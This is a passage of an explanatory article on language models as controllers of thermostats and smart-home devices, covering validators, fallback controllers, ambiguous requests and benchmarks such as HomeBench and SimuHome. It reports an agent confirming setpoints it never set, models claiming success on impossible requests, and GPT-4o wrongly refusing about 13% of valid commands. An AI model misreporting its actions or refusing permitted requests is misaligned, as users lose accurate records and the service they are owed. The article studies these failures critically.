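# Language models as controllers of physical devices: reliability, failure modes and deterministic fallbacks

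## How a thermostat decides, and what changes when a language model does it

A thermostat keeps a room near a chosen temperature, called the setpoint, by switching a heater on and off. Control engineers call it a controller because it reads a sensor and determines what an actuator does. The actuator is the part that acts on the world, here a heater or a gas valve. Most thermostats run a deterministic program, meaning fixed code that always gives the same output for the same input and stored state.

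Since 2023, researchers have tried giving some or all of this job to a language model, a program trained on text that produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) and rated none of the systems ready for industry to adopt now. Only fifteen of the studies dealt mainly with control, and twelve of those used only simulation.

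### The loop and its rule

A thermostat measures, decides, acts and measures again. The block diagram in *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a textbook chapter, runs from the desired temperature to the thermostat, the gas valve, the furnace and the house, which loses heat to the outside. The resulting room temperature goes back to the thermostat as its next input. Because each cycle starts with a new measurement, the thermostat can respond to an open door or a cold night without forecasting either.

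The decision itself takes very little code. Write *T* for the reading in °C and *u* for the action (1 for on, 0 for off) at step *k*. For a room that should stay between 19 and 21 °C, the rule is:

$$
u_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T_k \le 19 \\ 0 & \text{if } T_k \ge 21 \\ u_{k-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

A thermostat switches the heating on at a lower threshold and off at an upper one, and between the two it keeps its last action. Engineers call this hysteresis. Five readings from an imaginary evening illustrate it.

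| Reading | Last action | Part of the rule that applies | New action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.5 °C | off | at or below 19 | on |
| 20.2 °C | on | in between, keep last action | on |
| 21.1 °C | on | at or above 21 | off |
| 20.2 °C | off | in between, keep last action | off |
| 18.9 °C | off | at or below 19 | on |

The reading of 20.2 °C appears twice and leads to opposite actions. The program is still deterministic, because its stored state (the last action) differs between the two rows.

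According to the University of Exeter's teaching page *Types of Feedback Control*, almost all domestic thermostats use on-off control, and the gap between the switch-on and switch-off temperatures stops sensor noise from switching the heater rapidly near the setpoint. The temperature can still swing beyond these thresholds because the heating element keeps releasing stored heat after the power is off.

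Commercial thermostats add further limits. Siemens' *Temperature control*, a manual page for a room thermostat, lists a switching differential of 2 K in heating, the same width as the band from 19 to 21 °C, along with minimum and maximum setpoints. Google lists a narrower heating band for its Nest thermostats, 0.4 °C on either side of the target, and a minimum on-off time of five minutes for heat pumps and air conditioning. The code applies such limits at every step, whatever the temperature reading.

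PID control (proportional, integral, derivative) is a more elaborate method. It computes a graded output, such as 40% heater power, from the current error (the difference between setpoint and measurement), the sum of past errors and the error's rate of change. Including the sum removes the steady shortfall that remains when heater power depends only on the current error.

Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the building to search for the best sequence of actions over the coming hours. It applies the first action, then repeats the search at the next measurement. It can balance energy use against comfort in advance, but someone has to build the model and keep it accurate.

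### From text to a command

A language model produces text, so controlling a device with one requires ordinary code to prepare its input and interpret its output. This code first writes the sensor readings and instructions into a prompt, the text that the model receives. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the output is complete. The sampling temperature controls how random each pick is; at zero, the software picks the most probable token. More code then translates the finished text into an action.

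The thermostat's prompt could contain the hysteresis rule in plain English, the reading (18.5 °C), the last action (0) and an instruction to answer with a single 0 or 1. If the output is 1, the code switches the heater on.

Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model*, built the same arrangement for a simulated four-zone office. Every five minutes the model received text listing the zone temperatures, carbon dioxide levels, their latest changes, the outdoor conditions and the previous action. It had to return one JSON object (text organized into named fields) with a number for each of seven actuators: four zone dampers, an outdoor-air damper, a chilled-water valve and a fan. A parser checked that all seven fields were present and numeric, then clipped each value to its permitted range. The model also wrote out its reasoning,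 which the researchers stored for analysis but did not use to control the equipment.

An output's schema is the exact form it must have, which is seven named numbers in the office and a single 0 or 1 for the thermostat. A validator is fixed code that accepts or rejects the model's output before it reaches the actuator. When the output is missing, late or rejected, a fallback controller, also a deterministic program, takes over. For a thermostat, the existing hysteresis rule is a natural choice of fallback.

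Bhatt, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *ThermoLLM*, run the whole chain in a simulated five-zone office, where a model sets a heating and a cooling setpoint for every zone. Their validator rejects malformed JSON, missing values, heating setpoints outside 12 to 23.25 °C, cooling setpoints outside 23.25 to 30 °C, and any pair in which the heating setpoint is not below the cooling setpoint. If the validator rejects an output or the connection fails, the system switches immediately to rule-based setpoints without querying the model again.

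Checks like these catch malformed outputs and impossible values, but they miss bad decisions that are well formed. For example, an output of 0 in a room at 17 °C satisfies the thermostat's schema but leaves the room cold. Shioda and colleagues make the same point about clipping, which keeps commands in range but doesn't guarantee comfort, ventilation or stability.

### Where the model departs from fixed code

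The hysteresis program has only two possible outputs, but a language model can produce "1", "on", "The heater should be on" or a paragraph about insulation unless further code restricts its choice of tokens. Invalid outputs are rare in recent work. In one test by Shioda and colleagues, a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) produced 4 invalid outputs in 480 attempts at a sampling temperature of 0.6. Bhatt and colleagues report that their fallback acted in 0.07% of decisions, or about once a fortnight at one decision every fifteen minutes. The models, tasks and settings differ too much for a useful comparison of the two rates, but either rate would justify a validator.

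The wording of a prompt can also affect control, because the instructions are part of the model's input, whereas renaming a variable or rewriting a comment in code changes nothing. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025), a greenhouse study, uses a prompt template in which code fills in the target, current and ambient temperatures. The template then asks for a heater duty cycle (the share of time that the heater is on) and a fan state. In one version, a sentence puts minimal fan use ahead of temperature accuracy. An operator can conveniently retune the controller by editing that sentence, but an edit meant only to improve clarity can also shift the control behaviour, so a changed prompt needs testing like changed code.

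The middle branch of the hysteresis rule depends on the last action, which a coded thermostat keeps in a variable. A language model used in this way keeps nothing from one request to the next, so code must write the last action into every prompt. Without it, the prompts for the second and fourth rows of the table, both at 20.2 °C, would be identical. Larger systems need more history. Bhatt and colleagues include the previous ten steps, which cover two and a half hours of temperatures, occupancy, sunshine, setpoints and power use. They also record both the action the model produced and the action the simulator applied, because the two differ whenever the fallback takes over. Likewise, if the model controlling a thermostat gives an invalid output and the fallback turns the heater on, the next prompt must give the last action as 1.

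The fourth difference is response time. A thermostat compares two numbers in a tiny fraction of a second, every time. Requests in the ThermoLLM tests took 4.08 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.31. DARLIN, an earlier language-model controller that first summarises research literature, took 6.22 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.85. A four-second wait doesn't matter in a room that needs many minutes to warm by a degree, but it might matter for a fast damper. Neubauer and colleagues report that HVAC control loops take from seconds to several minutes, and that systems in which a model works through several steps and tools take seconds to minutes per cycle. Whatever the average response time, the code around the model needs a deadline after which it stops waiting.

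Setting the sampling temperature to zero does not remove all variation. Bhatt and colleagues did so and still saw output length vary with the server's computation. The effect on the building depended heavily on the prompt's contents. Over five repeats of the same simulated June week in Arizona, with the same model and settings, energy use under ThermoLLM had a mean of about 305 kWh and a standard deviation of 0.27 kWh. Under DARLIN, the mean was about 335 kWh and the standard deviation was 35.61 kWh. Bhatt and colleagues attribute the difference to DARLIN's literature summaries, which the model writes afresh at each step and then uses in its next decision. This mechanism is plausible because variation in the generated text can affect the decisions based on it, but one building in one week is thin evidence for a general rule.

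### Four roles, and an override in each

How much this matters depends on which part of the job the model does. An override occurs when the model's output takes effect and the fixed program would have done something else. The examples all use the same thermostat, with a setpoint of 20 °C and thresholds at 19 °C and 21 °C.

A model that interprets requests translates a person's words into commands from the command set, the complete list of actions and values that the device accepts. It turns "It's cold in here" into a setpoint of 22 °C, and the coded rule then switches the heater on at 21 °C and off at 23 °C. If someone asks the thermostat to open a window, no command does that, so a fixed program would report an error and leave the setpoint unchanged. If the model instead lowers the setpoint to 17 °C, it has used a valid command to produce an override, and the room can cool to 16 °C before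 the heater starts.

An executor applies a rule that somebody has already written. If the room is at 20.2 °C and the heater was off, the rule gives 0 and the heater should stay off. If the model outputs 1, the heater starts. Every override in this role is an error, and these errors are easy to count by running the coded rule alongside the model and comparing their outputs, as researchers did over 1,000 steps with a simulated heater. They are harder to prevent because the validator cannot detect a wrong 1 from its form. It would have to compute the rule itself, and the model would then contribute nothing to the action.

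A direct chooser receives a goal and picks the actuator values without a rule to follow. The greenhouse template and the office with seven actuators both work this way. At 20.2 °C with the heater off, the model might output 30% power because the outdoor temperature is falling fast, whereas the hysteresis rule would have waited until 19 °C. Such an override could be an improvement or a waste of energy, and the only way to tell is to measure the temperatures and energy use that follow. A validator can keep the power between 0 and 100% but can't determine whether 30% was sensible.

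A supervisor adjusts setpoints or chooses among controllers, while fixed code drives the actuators. ThermoLLM is a supervisor. Every fifteen minutes, the model plans 75 minutes of setpoints, and the system applies only the first fifteen minutes of the plan. An interpreter also changes setpoints, but only when a person asks. If a supervisor detects that the house is empty and lowers the setpoint from 20 to 16 °C, the heater stays off at 18.5 °C, where the original setting would have started it. Code still applies the hysteresis rule at every reading, and if the model answers late, the previous setpoint stays in force. Limits are also simple to enforce at this level. Siemens gives 18 to 25 °C as an example of an adjustable range, and a validator with those limits would reject the 16 °C setpoint.

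Neubauer and colleagues classify the model's role separately from who checks its output before it takes effect. Their scale for checking has four levels: the model advises and a person decides; the model drafts something and a person reviews it; the model acts alone where little is at stake; or the model acts alone where safety is at stake. Four of the 66 studies in their review reached the third level and none reached the fourth. For models that advise on top of model predictive control, they insist that the language model must not override the numerical solver and that a hard-coded fallback must be in place. They found no such fallback and no independent watchdog on the sensors in the prototypes they reviewed. ThermoLLM, which appeared after their search closed in March 2026, has a validator and a fallback, but so far only in simulation.

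## Turning "it's cold" into a thermostat setting

Interpreting requests is the easiest of the four roles to try out, because it takes only a list of commands and a chat window. Terence Eden's blog post *The Fediverse of Things* (2024) proposed private social-media accounts for the rooms and light bulbs of a house, so that the owner could write to the thermostat and ask for 19 °C. A thermostat's own program can't interpret such a message, so Steve Bate, a programmer, tried using ChatGPT to translate it into commands. RSS Parrot's *Steve Bate*, an automated relay of his blog, dates his post about the test to 8 April 2024. The test is too old to show how current models perform, but its outputs are short enough to check field by field.

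### Three requests to ChatGPT

Bate typed each prompt into ChatGPT's web page and did not connect a real device. The prompt contained JSON templates for three commands: turn a device on, turn it off, and set a thermostat to a temperature. It also gave the names of a living-room lamp and a bedroom fan. Bate instructed ChatGPT to convert Fahrenheit to Celsius, mark a relative change with a plus or minus sign, and return a list if the request had several parts. Each command also needed a `prompt` field repeating the user's request and an `explanation` field with the reasoning.

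| Request | Device and action | `value` field | `prompt` field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the temperature to 19°C | thermostat, SET | "19" | the request, word for word |
| "It's cold" | thermostat, SET | "+2" | an instruction to raise the temperature by 2 °C |
| Set 68°F and fix the dark living room | living-room lamp, ON | none | the half about the darkness |
| (same request, second command) | thermostat, SET | 20 | a request for 20 °C |

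All four commands name a sensible device and action. ChatGPT picked the thermostat although no request mentioned it, and it picked the lamp for a complaint about darkness. Bate called the results surprisingly good, and ChatGPT did interpret the requests well. But he showed only one output per request, so the test doesn't measure how often ChatGPT makes mistakes.

### What fixed code would do with the answers

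A program has to read these commands before any heater comes on, and it would have trouble with the temperatures because their data type varies. The first output gives the value as text ("19", in quotation marks), and the last gives it as the number 20. This is partly due to the prompt, whose template put the temperature in quotation marks while the instructions asked for the numeric value only.

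Programming languages differ in how they handle a setpoint stored as text rather than a number. Suppose the hysteresis rule runs in JavaScript and sets its thresholds by subtracting 1 from the setpoint and adding 1 to it. With the text "19", the subtraction gives 18 because JavaScript first converts the text to a number, but the addition joins the characters and gives "191". The heater would switch on at 18 °C and never switch off. Python stops with an error at either calculation, which is safer as long as a fallback controller takes over.

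The relative change can also cause an error. A number in JSON can't begin with a plus sign, so "+2" has to be text. If a programmer deals with the mixed types by converting every value to a number, "+2" becomes 2, and the complaint about the cold sets the thermostat to 2 °C. A minimum setpoint would catch that, but it wouldn't help with a dimmer, where "+20" would turn a lamp at 60% down to 20%, which is a valid setting.

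The `prompt` field should have held the user's own words, but in two cases it holds ChatGPT's interpretation of them. A log built from this field would show that somebody asked for 20 °C, and the original 68°F would appear only in the free-text explanation. Anyone looking into a wrong conversion would start from an incorrect record of the request. The program already has the original request, so it should store that and not ask the model for a copy.

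A tighter schema removes most of these problems. It could have separate fields for the device, the type of setting (either "absolute" or "relative"), the value (which must be a number), and the unit. The model would then output 68 and F, and fixed code would convert this to Celsius as (68 − 32) × 5/9 = 20.

Newer models still make formatting mistakes. *SMH-Bench* (2026) tested 13 language models in simulated homes and analyzed the failures of one, DeepSeek-V3.2. The most common failures were missing or malformed fields.

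### What a request can leave out

A good schema doesn't help when the request itself is incomplete. The software can then guess, ask or do nothing. Let *p* be the probability that its best guess is right, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong guess, *A* the cost of bothering the user with a question, and *N* the cost of leaving the request undone. Guessing is the cheapest choice when

$$
(1-p)\,C < A \quad \text{and} \quad (1-p)\,C < N .
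$$

Nobody can measure these consequences exactly in a home, but rough estimates are enough. A setpoint two degrees too high wastes a little gas, and the user can correct it with one more sentence. An unlocked front door at night could do far more harm. A model that is 80% likely to be right should therefore guess about the heating but ask about the lock.

Code can usually work out a missing unit. A room thermostat with a range of 5 to 30 °C covers 41 to 86 °F, and no number lies in both ranges, so "set it to 68" must mean Fahrenheit and the code can act without asking. Relative changes are harder, since "down by 5" could mean 5 °C or 5 °F, which is 2.8 °C. The code can still reasonably assume the household's usual unit, because a wrong guess leaves the room only about 2 °C off. For an oven, the system should ask, because 200 is a plausible setting in both units and the two temperatures are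 more than 100 °C apart.

Commands that didn't name the device caused no problem in Bate's test because the home had only one thermostat. In a home with one upstairs and one downstairs, the same command could mean either one. *PEC-Home* (2026) describes such omissions as developing over long use. In its example, a user first asks for the bedroom air conditioner to be set to 26 degrees at 10 pm, then leaves out the room, and finally leaves out the operation and the temperature too.

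*Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) gave three small open-weight models the request "turn off the light" in a home with one light in the living room and another on the balcony. All three turned off the living-room light. A user sees that kind of mistake at once, but a wrong guess about a heater can warm an empty floor all day, so it is worth asking "upstairs or downstairs?" unless the software knows where the speaker is. The software may also do nothing, but only if it tells the user why.

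A request for a relative change, such as "a bit warmer", doesn't specify an amount and often leaves out the starting temperature. Masood and colleagues gave the models a starting temperature of 21 °C and counted only 22 °C as correct. The two larger models answered 22 °C and the smallest answered 24 °C. Bate's +2 would have produced 23 °C and failed the test, though few people would complain about that temperature. It is therefore better to guess a small amount than to ask the user for one.

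Adding the change to the wrong baseline can cause a worse error. Suppose the setpoint is 21 °C and the room, still warming up, is at 16 °C. An increase of 2 °C gives 23 °C if it is added to the setpoint but 18 °C if it is added to the room temperature, which turns the heating down when the user asked for more warmth. Bate's command format doesn't specify which baseline to use. A programmer can decide once that changes always apply to the setpoint, so the system doesn't need to ask the user.

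Fixed code should also do the arithmetic. Masood and colleagues' system, Trail, computes "2 degrees cooler" from the stored value. They tested it on 200 requests for changes that would stay within the device's range from one starting state but exceed it from another. Trail got 99.5% right, compared with 47% for a language model of similar size trained on smart-home requests to write whole commands.

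**Conflicting requests** are another problem, even when each one is clear. In *Integration of Large Language Models into Control Systems for Shared Appliances* (2024), Montet, Löwenmark and colleagues let a GPT-4 agent change the setpoint of a PID controller for a simulated boiler. Three invented users preferred 20, 21 and 22 °C. The agent followed the latest request unless it was wholly unreasonable, such as 42 °C, and users who insisted got setpoints much too cold for a building. Each prompt included only the last two messages, so the agent had little record of what the other users wanted.

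An ordinary wall thermostat also follows the latest request. When two people disagree over whether to set 20 or 22 °C, the choice hardly matters, and keeping the old setpoint until they agree does little harm. Asking the person who spoke last won't settle the dispute. At 12 °C somebody could fall ill, so a fixed minimum should apply whoever is asking. The household should make these rules, and code can then apply them.

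In the same tests, the agent sometimes confirmed a new setpoint that it had not set. This is a problem for guessing in general, because a wrong guess does little harm only if the user can notice and correct it. The confirmation should therefore come from code that reads the setpoint back from the thermostat.

A user who states a goal instead of a command leaves the most to interpretation. "It's cold" might call for more heating, less air conditioning or a closed window, or it might be a remark to someone else in the room, in which case the system should do nothing. If the thermostat is the only relevant device, raising it two degrees is a fair guess. If a window is open in January, the same guess wastes heat for hours, and it would be better to ask the user first.

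### The Sasha study of vague goals

In *Sasha* (2023), King, Yu and colleagues studied such goals before Bate. They wrote 40 vague commands, including "make it less chilly in here" and "help me lower my power bill", and ran each one in three modelled homes. The simplest had only lights, another also had climate control and entertainment, and the largest added security devices, a robot vacuum and other appliances. A prototype sent a language model the command and a JSON description of the home in a single prompt, with an instruction to reject any command that no device could serve.

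Twenty people gave GPT-4's plans 600 ratings, five per plan. They were consistently satisfied with 47% of the plans and divided over another 40%. They liked its plan for "help me wind down", which dimmed the lights, turned off the television and set the thermostat to 68 degrees. They disagreed about its plan for "turn off the thermostat when I don't need it", because they had different ideas about when a thermostat is needed.

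King and colleagues identified seven kinds of failure from the raters' comments. When the home could carry out the command, the most common failure was adding unneeded devices. Raters were harshest on plans that used an irrelevant device because no suitable one existed, such as telling a smart speaker to stop cleaning. At a sampling temperature of zero, GPT-4 acted without a relevant device in 16% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 32%. The smaller of two Llama 2 models also produced unusable JSON 38% of the time, while GPT-4 never did.

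The improved system, Sasha, splits the job into steps. The model first checks only whether any device in the home is relevant. If none is, Sasha reports this and invites the user to explain. Otherwise the model picks the devices and then their settings, and the user can object afterwards. With GPT-4, actions without a relevant device fell by 15 percentage points, to about 1%, while wrongly rejected commands rose by 4 points. With GPT-3.5, the former fell by 16 points and the latter rose by 3. This trade-off is clearly good for a door lock, but for a heater it depends on how much people mind repeating themselves.

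However, this step doesn't establish what the user meant. In a home with a thermostat, "make it less chilly" passes the check, and Sasha chooses a temperature without asking how much warmer the room should be. The prompts also didn't include the devices' current settings. King and colleagues point out that, at a sampling temperature of zero, "light it up a bit" would always produce the same brightness. In the same way, "make it less chilly" could set a thermostat to 22 °C when it was already at 23 °C.

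Seven people then tried Sasha in a laboratory fitted out as a home, with lights, curtains, a fan and kitchen appliances but no thermostat. They gave 198 commands and typically needed about three to reach a goal. They gave corrective feedback 0.27 times per command, and Sasha rejected 6% of commands. One participant asked for a cooler tone in the reading lamp and got deep blue, then objected and got deep red. Acting first and correcting later suits lamps and music, where people notice a mistake immediately, but a wrong thermostat setting takes many minutes to notice.

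### When household agents ask

Later benchmarks more directly test the choice between acting and asking. *SimuHome* (2025) includes requests that only hint at a need, and impossible requests that the agent must recognise and explain. *SMH-Bench* has 150 ambiguous tasks, including complaints about comfort and requests with a missing detail, and the agent should act on some and ask a question about others.

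Each model took the test twice. In one run it received a summary of the home's state and had to answer at once. In the other it started with little more than a list of rooms and devices and could query the home before it acted or asked. Twelve of the 13 models did better on the ambiguous tasks when they could query.

| Model | Success when answering at once | Success with queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.7% | 92.0% |
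| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.0% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 60.7% | 52.0% |

*SMH-Bench* suggests that models tend to act on too little information when they get no feedback from the home. When DeepSeek-V3.2 had to answer at once, one of its main errors was choosing wrongly between acting and asking. GPT-5 judged whether a clarifying question was appropriate, and human experts agreed with its judgements in 98% of a sample of 200. For a thermostat, a simple remedy is for the software to let the model look up the setpoint, the room temperature and whether the windows are open before it asks the user a question.

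To handle uncertainty, Trail uses a model that scores listed options instead of writing text, first for the room, then the device, then the operation. Each list includes "none". Code multiplies the probabilities of the three chosen options and refuses the request if the product is below 0.27. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, for example, the product is 0.24 and Trail refuses. Bate had suggested a similar stage-by-stage narrowing for homes with many devices but didn't test it.

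Trail correctly refused "turn off the light" in the home with two lights, but when asked for "a bit warmer" at 21 °C, it set the thermostat to 26 °C. This probably happened because Trail picks the temperature only after checking its confidence in the room, device and operation, and can pick any value in the thermostat's range of 16 to 30 °C. A fixed limit of two degrees on changes where the user gives no amount would have prevented the jump. Trail's single confidence threshold is also crude, because by the cost rule a lock needs a higher threshold than a lamp.

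Vague wording remains difficult. Trail was 99.4% accurate on requests in the original wording of HomeBench, an earlier benchmark whose requests nearly always name the room, the device and the value. Its accuracy fell to 88.5% on colloquial versions that still gave every detail, and to 70.3% on versions that stated only a goal. Masood and colleagues also rebuilt Sasha with a small 2026 model and measured 40.6% on the goal-only requests. The scoring puts Sasha at a disadvantage because it accepts only one exact set of commands, and Sasha was designed to find creative ones.

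Too many questions make an assistant tiresome, so some designs limit them. *ZeroHero* (2026) limits how many questions its text-based household agent can ask. The model that supplies the agent's training examples is told to ask instead of guessing, never to ask for the same information twice, and to act once it reaches the limit. The last instruction forces a guess, and a thermostat would do better to keep its current setpoint.

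A system that remembers the answers can also ask fewer questions. Trail stores each user's preferences and nicknames for devices, so a household could define "my usual temperature" once. On requests that depended on earlier conversation, Trail was right 75.6% of the time, compared with 42.5% for a model that had the whole conversation in its prompt.

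## Requests the device cannot carry out

A request can be clear and still be out-of-set, meaning that no command in the device's command set can fulfil it. For example, a thermostat that heats only the living room and accepts setpoints from 10 to 30 °C cannot dry the air, heat the garage or be set to 90 degrees. The last request is out of range in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, since 90 °F is 32.2 °C.

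A fixed program looks up the room and the function, checks the value against the limits, and returns an error at the first mismatch, so the setpoint stays at 20 °C. The error message may be unhelpful, and the program may return the same one for "dry the air" as for a string of random letters.

### Five possible responses

A language model can refuse too, but it has four other options.

| Response | "Set it to 90 degrees" | "Dry the air" | "Heat the garage" |
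|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | explain that the range is 10 to 30 °C | explain that it can only heat | explain that it serves only the living room |
| Ask | ask for a temperature within the range | ask whether a warmer room would help | ask whether to heat the living room |
| Substitute | set 30 °C | set 24 °C | set the living room to 24 °C |
| Invent a command | send a setpoint of 90 °C | send a "dry" mode | send a setpoint for the garage |
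| Claim success | confirm 90 degrees | confirm that the air is drying | confirm that the garage is warming up |

Whether the model refuses a request or asks the user a question, the heater runs as it would under the fixed program. A question is worth the user's time only if some answer leads to a valid command, so asking is useful for the 90-degree request but nearly pointless for the garage request.

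Substituting an action the device can perform for a request it cannot carry out changes the heating, so it is an override. This can be reasonable. A user who asked for 90 and meant °F would find 30 °C close enough, and for a user who asked for drier air, warming the room lowers the relative humidity, although it does not remove water from the air. But a user who typed 90 instead of 19 gets the hottest setting available, and heating the living room does not help a user who asked for a warmer garage.

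An invented command does no harm as long as the device's own code rejects it. A false claim of success doesn't affect the heater either, but the user stops looking for another way to warm the garage. These responses can also occur together. For example, a model might turn up the heat in the living room and then tell the user that the garage is warming.

### How HomeBench tests impossible requests

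*HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of whether models reject requests that a device cannot carry out. It simulates 100 homes, each with twelve rooms and at least 47 devices. The code that furnished each room also listed devices it had left out. For example, it gave a living room either an air conditioner or both a heater and a fan, and listed the alternative as left out.

An invalid instruction names a device the room lacks or a function the device lacks. GPT-3.5 turned both valid and invalid commands into ordinary English, so the wording does not distinguish them. For example, "Pause the media player in the living room" is invalid only because that living room has no media player. The garage and "dry the air" examples would fit this scheme, but the 90 degrees example would not, because Li and colleagues did not build invalid instructions from out-of-range values.

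The prompt lists the state and functions of every device in the home and instructs the model to output `error_input` for anything that doesn't exist, so the model can reject a request but can't ask about it. The model succeeds on an instruction only if it gets every operation right, so if a user makes three impossible requests in one sentence, it must output `error_input` three times. A second measure, F1, gives partial credit by combining the share of the model's outputs that are correct with the share of the required outputs it produced.

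The test set has 17,366 instructions. Of these, 6,187 are valid requests for one device and 6,765 are invalid requests for one device. Another 245 are valid requests for several devices, 97 are wholly invalid requests for several devices, and 4,072 mix valid and invalid parts. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the 13 models, with zero and four examples in the prompt.

| Model | Examples | Valid, one device | Invalid, one device | Valid, several | Invalid, several | Mixed |
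|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 30.4 | 0.0 | 13.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | four | 67.0 | 14.1 | 37.6 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | 71.1 | 39.1 | 45.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | four | 80.0 | 58.6 | 54.7 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | none | 46.7 | 79.1 | 13.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| GPT-4o | four | 74.3 | 87.1 | 45.7 | 61.9 | 23.4 |
| o3-mini | none | 27.6 | 45.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
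| o3-mini | four | 83.8 | 88.4 | 57.5 | 64.0 | 38.5 |

How well a model carries out valid requests is a poor guide to how well it rejects invalid ones. With four examples, Qwen2.5-7B carried out two thirds of the valid single-device requests but rejected only a seventh of the invalid ones. A larger model can also be worse at rejecting invalid requests. Qwen2.5-72B did better than Qwen2.5-32B on valid single-device requests but rejected only 35.8% of the invalid ones, compared with 69.3% for the smaller model.

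The zero success rates on wholly invalid requests, including the GPT-4o result that Li and colleagues put in their abstract, are probably due largely to the scoring. These requests contain 2.3 operations on average, and the scoring expects an `error_input` for each operation. A model that answered each request with a single `error_input` would therefore have a success rate of zero, even though it changed nothing in the home. All its outputs would be correct, but they would cover only 1/2.3, or 43%, of those required, for an F1 of about 61%. GPT-4o's F1 without examples was close to that, at 55%. Once examples had shown it the expected format, its success rate rose to 61.9%.

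The low scores on mixed requests also have a simple explanation. They contain about six operations each, and if a model gets each one right 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right in

$$
0.85^6 \approx 0.38
$$

or 38% of cases. This is almost exactly o3-mini's result with examples, where its F1 was 86%. For a household, the partial score is often more informative, since five correct operations and one wrong one are better than six wrong ones. It depends on which one is wrong, of course.

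### Refusing too little and too much

Li and colleagues also classified GPT-4o's errors, and attributed all 873 failures on invalid single-device requests to overlooking information in the prompt. In one example, the user asked for the storage room's air purifier to be set to a strong mode. The room had no air purifier, but GPT-4o output a command for one. The success rate counts this error the same as switching on a purifier in another room, although only the latter would change anything in the home.

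GPT-4o also wrongly rejected 805 of the 6,187 valid single-device requests, or 13%. In one case it refused to set a light to 50% brightness, apparently because the light was off.

Rejecting valid requests matters more in a real home than in the benchmark, where over half of the single-device requests are invalid. Suppose that only 50 of 1,000 household requests are impossible. At GPT-4o's rates, the system would correctly reject about 44 of them, but it would also reject about 124 of the 950 requests it could carry out. Roughly three in four rejections would then be wrong, and people would soon stop believing them.

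### Examples, retrieval and training

Examples in the prompt helped every model overall. A single valid example raised Qwen2.5-7B's success on valid single-device requests from 30.4% to 73.4%, but four examples of different types raised it only to 67.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that the examples confused the model because they showed requests and commands without the state of the home.

They also tried retrieval, which means searching a long text for the relevant part and giving the model only that part. The home descriptions ran to over 3,000 tokens, so a search picked out the rooms that best matched the request. This improved results on invalid requests but worsened them on valid ones, because the search was poor. For 74% of single-device requests, it returned no useful information about the device's state. With no matching device in its input, the model output `error_input`, which was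 correct whenever the request was invalid. A program that rejected everything would score 100% on the invalid requests, so a rejection rate means little without the success rate on valid requests.

Li and colleagues got better results by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, or training it further, on HomeBench's 138,917 training instructions. Its success rate rose above 80% on valid and invalid single-device requests and on wholly invalid requests for several devices. The rate stayed below 70% on valid requests for several devices and on mixed ones, but the fine-tuned model beat GPT-4o with examples on every type. The results held up for beds and pet feeders, which the training data didn't include. This suggests that the model learned to check the list of devices, although the new requests came from the same generator as the training data.

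### Newer models

The models tested in HomeBench are now old. *SimuHome* tested models as recent as GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, on 300 possible and 300 impossible requests. The agents could query the simulated home before answering, and another language model judged whether they had recognised the problem and explained it. The table gives success rates on four of the six types of impossible request, with 50 requests per type.

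| Model | Question about a missing device | Command to a missing device | Complaint that no device can relieve | Contradictory times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 88% | 44% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 72% | 56% | 94% |
| GPT-5.1 | 94% | 92% | 50% | 100% |

GPT-5.1 nearly always detected when a named device was missing, but it took an average of 54 seconds on these commands, compared with 9 seconds for GPT-4.1. A fixed program can do the same check just by looking up the device in a list. GPT-5.1 failed half the time when the user only complained, for example about a cold office with no heat pump or a hot living room whose cooling was already at maximum. It also failed on 56% of requests with impossible deadlines, such as having two machines finish by half past five when one needs longer.

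GPT-4.1's failures on complaints are especially relevant to the garage. In 23 of 28 cases, it detected the problem and then handled it wrongly. When a user wanted a warmer kitchen and the kitchen had no heat pump, it operated the one in the living room, even though it had the information it needed and the prompt had told it to state explicitly when a device didn't exist.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 204 of GPT-5.1's successful runs also improved its handling of these requests, by 22 percentage points on questions about missing devices but only 2 points on impossible complaints. It is easier to learn to look up a device and decline than to work out what a complaint would require and recognize that nothing in the home can provide it.

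Two benchmarks from 2026 include newer models but reveal less about refusals. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on spoken requests accompanied by pictures and sounds of the room. About 29% of the requests are impossible. In one, a boy asks for less humidity in his room, which has no device that can lower it. The agent should explain this without changing any devices in the room where he is standing. When the user named the device aloud, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal in 81.0% of cases, compared with 82.1% for people. These scores combine possible and impossible requests, so they don't show how often the model made wrong substitutions.

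None of the seven categories in *SMH-Bench* covers impossible requests. DeepSeek-V3.2's errors included invalid actions, though, such as commands with wrong names, and the simulator rejected these without changing the home.

### Why the schema needs a way to say no

Invented commands are the easiest of the five responses to prevent. Software can restrict the model while it writes, rather than checking the output afterwards. At each step, the software sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and rescales the rest. This method, called constrained output, guarantees that a finished answer has a valid form.

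The guarantee has a cost when no valid answer is right. Suppose the thermostat's schema allows only a whole-number setpoint from 10 to 30 °C, and the user asks it to dry the air. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each complete answer as one choice. If *p(a)* is the probability of answer *a* without the restriction and *V* is the set of valid answers, the restricted probability is

$$
p'(a) = \frac{p(a)}{\sum_{b \in V} p(b)} \quad \text{for } a \in V .
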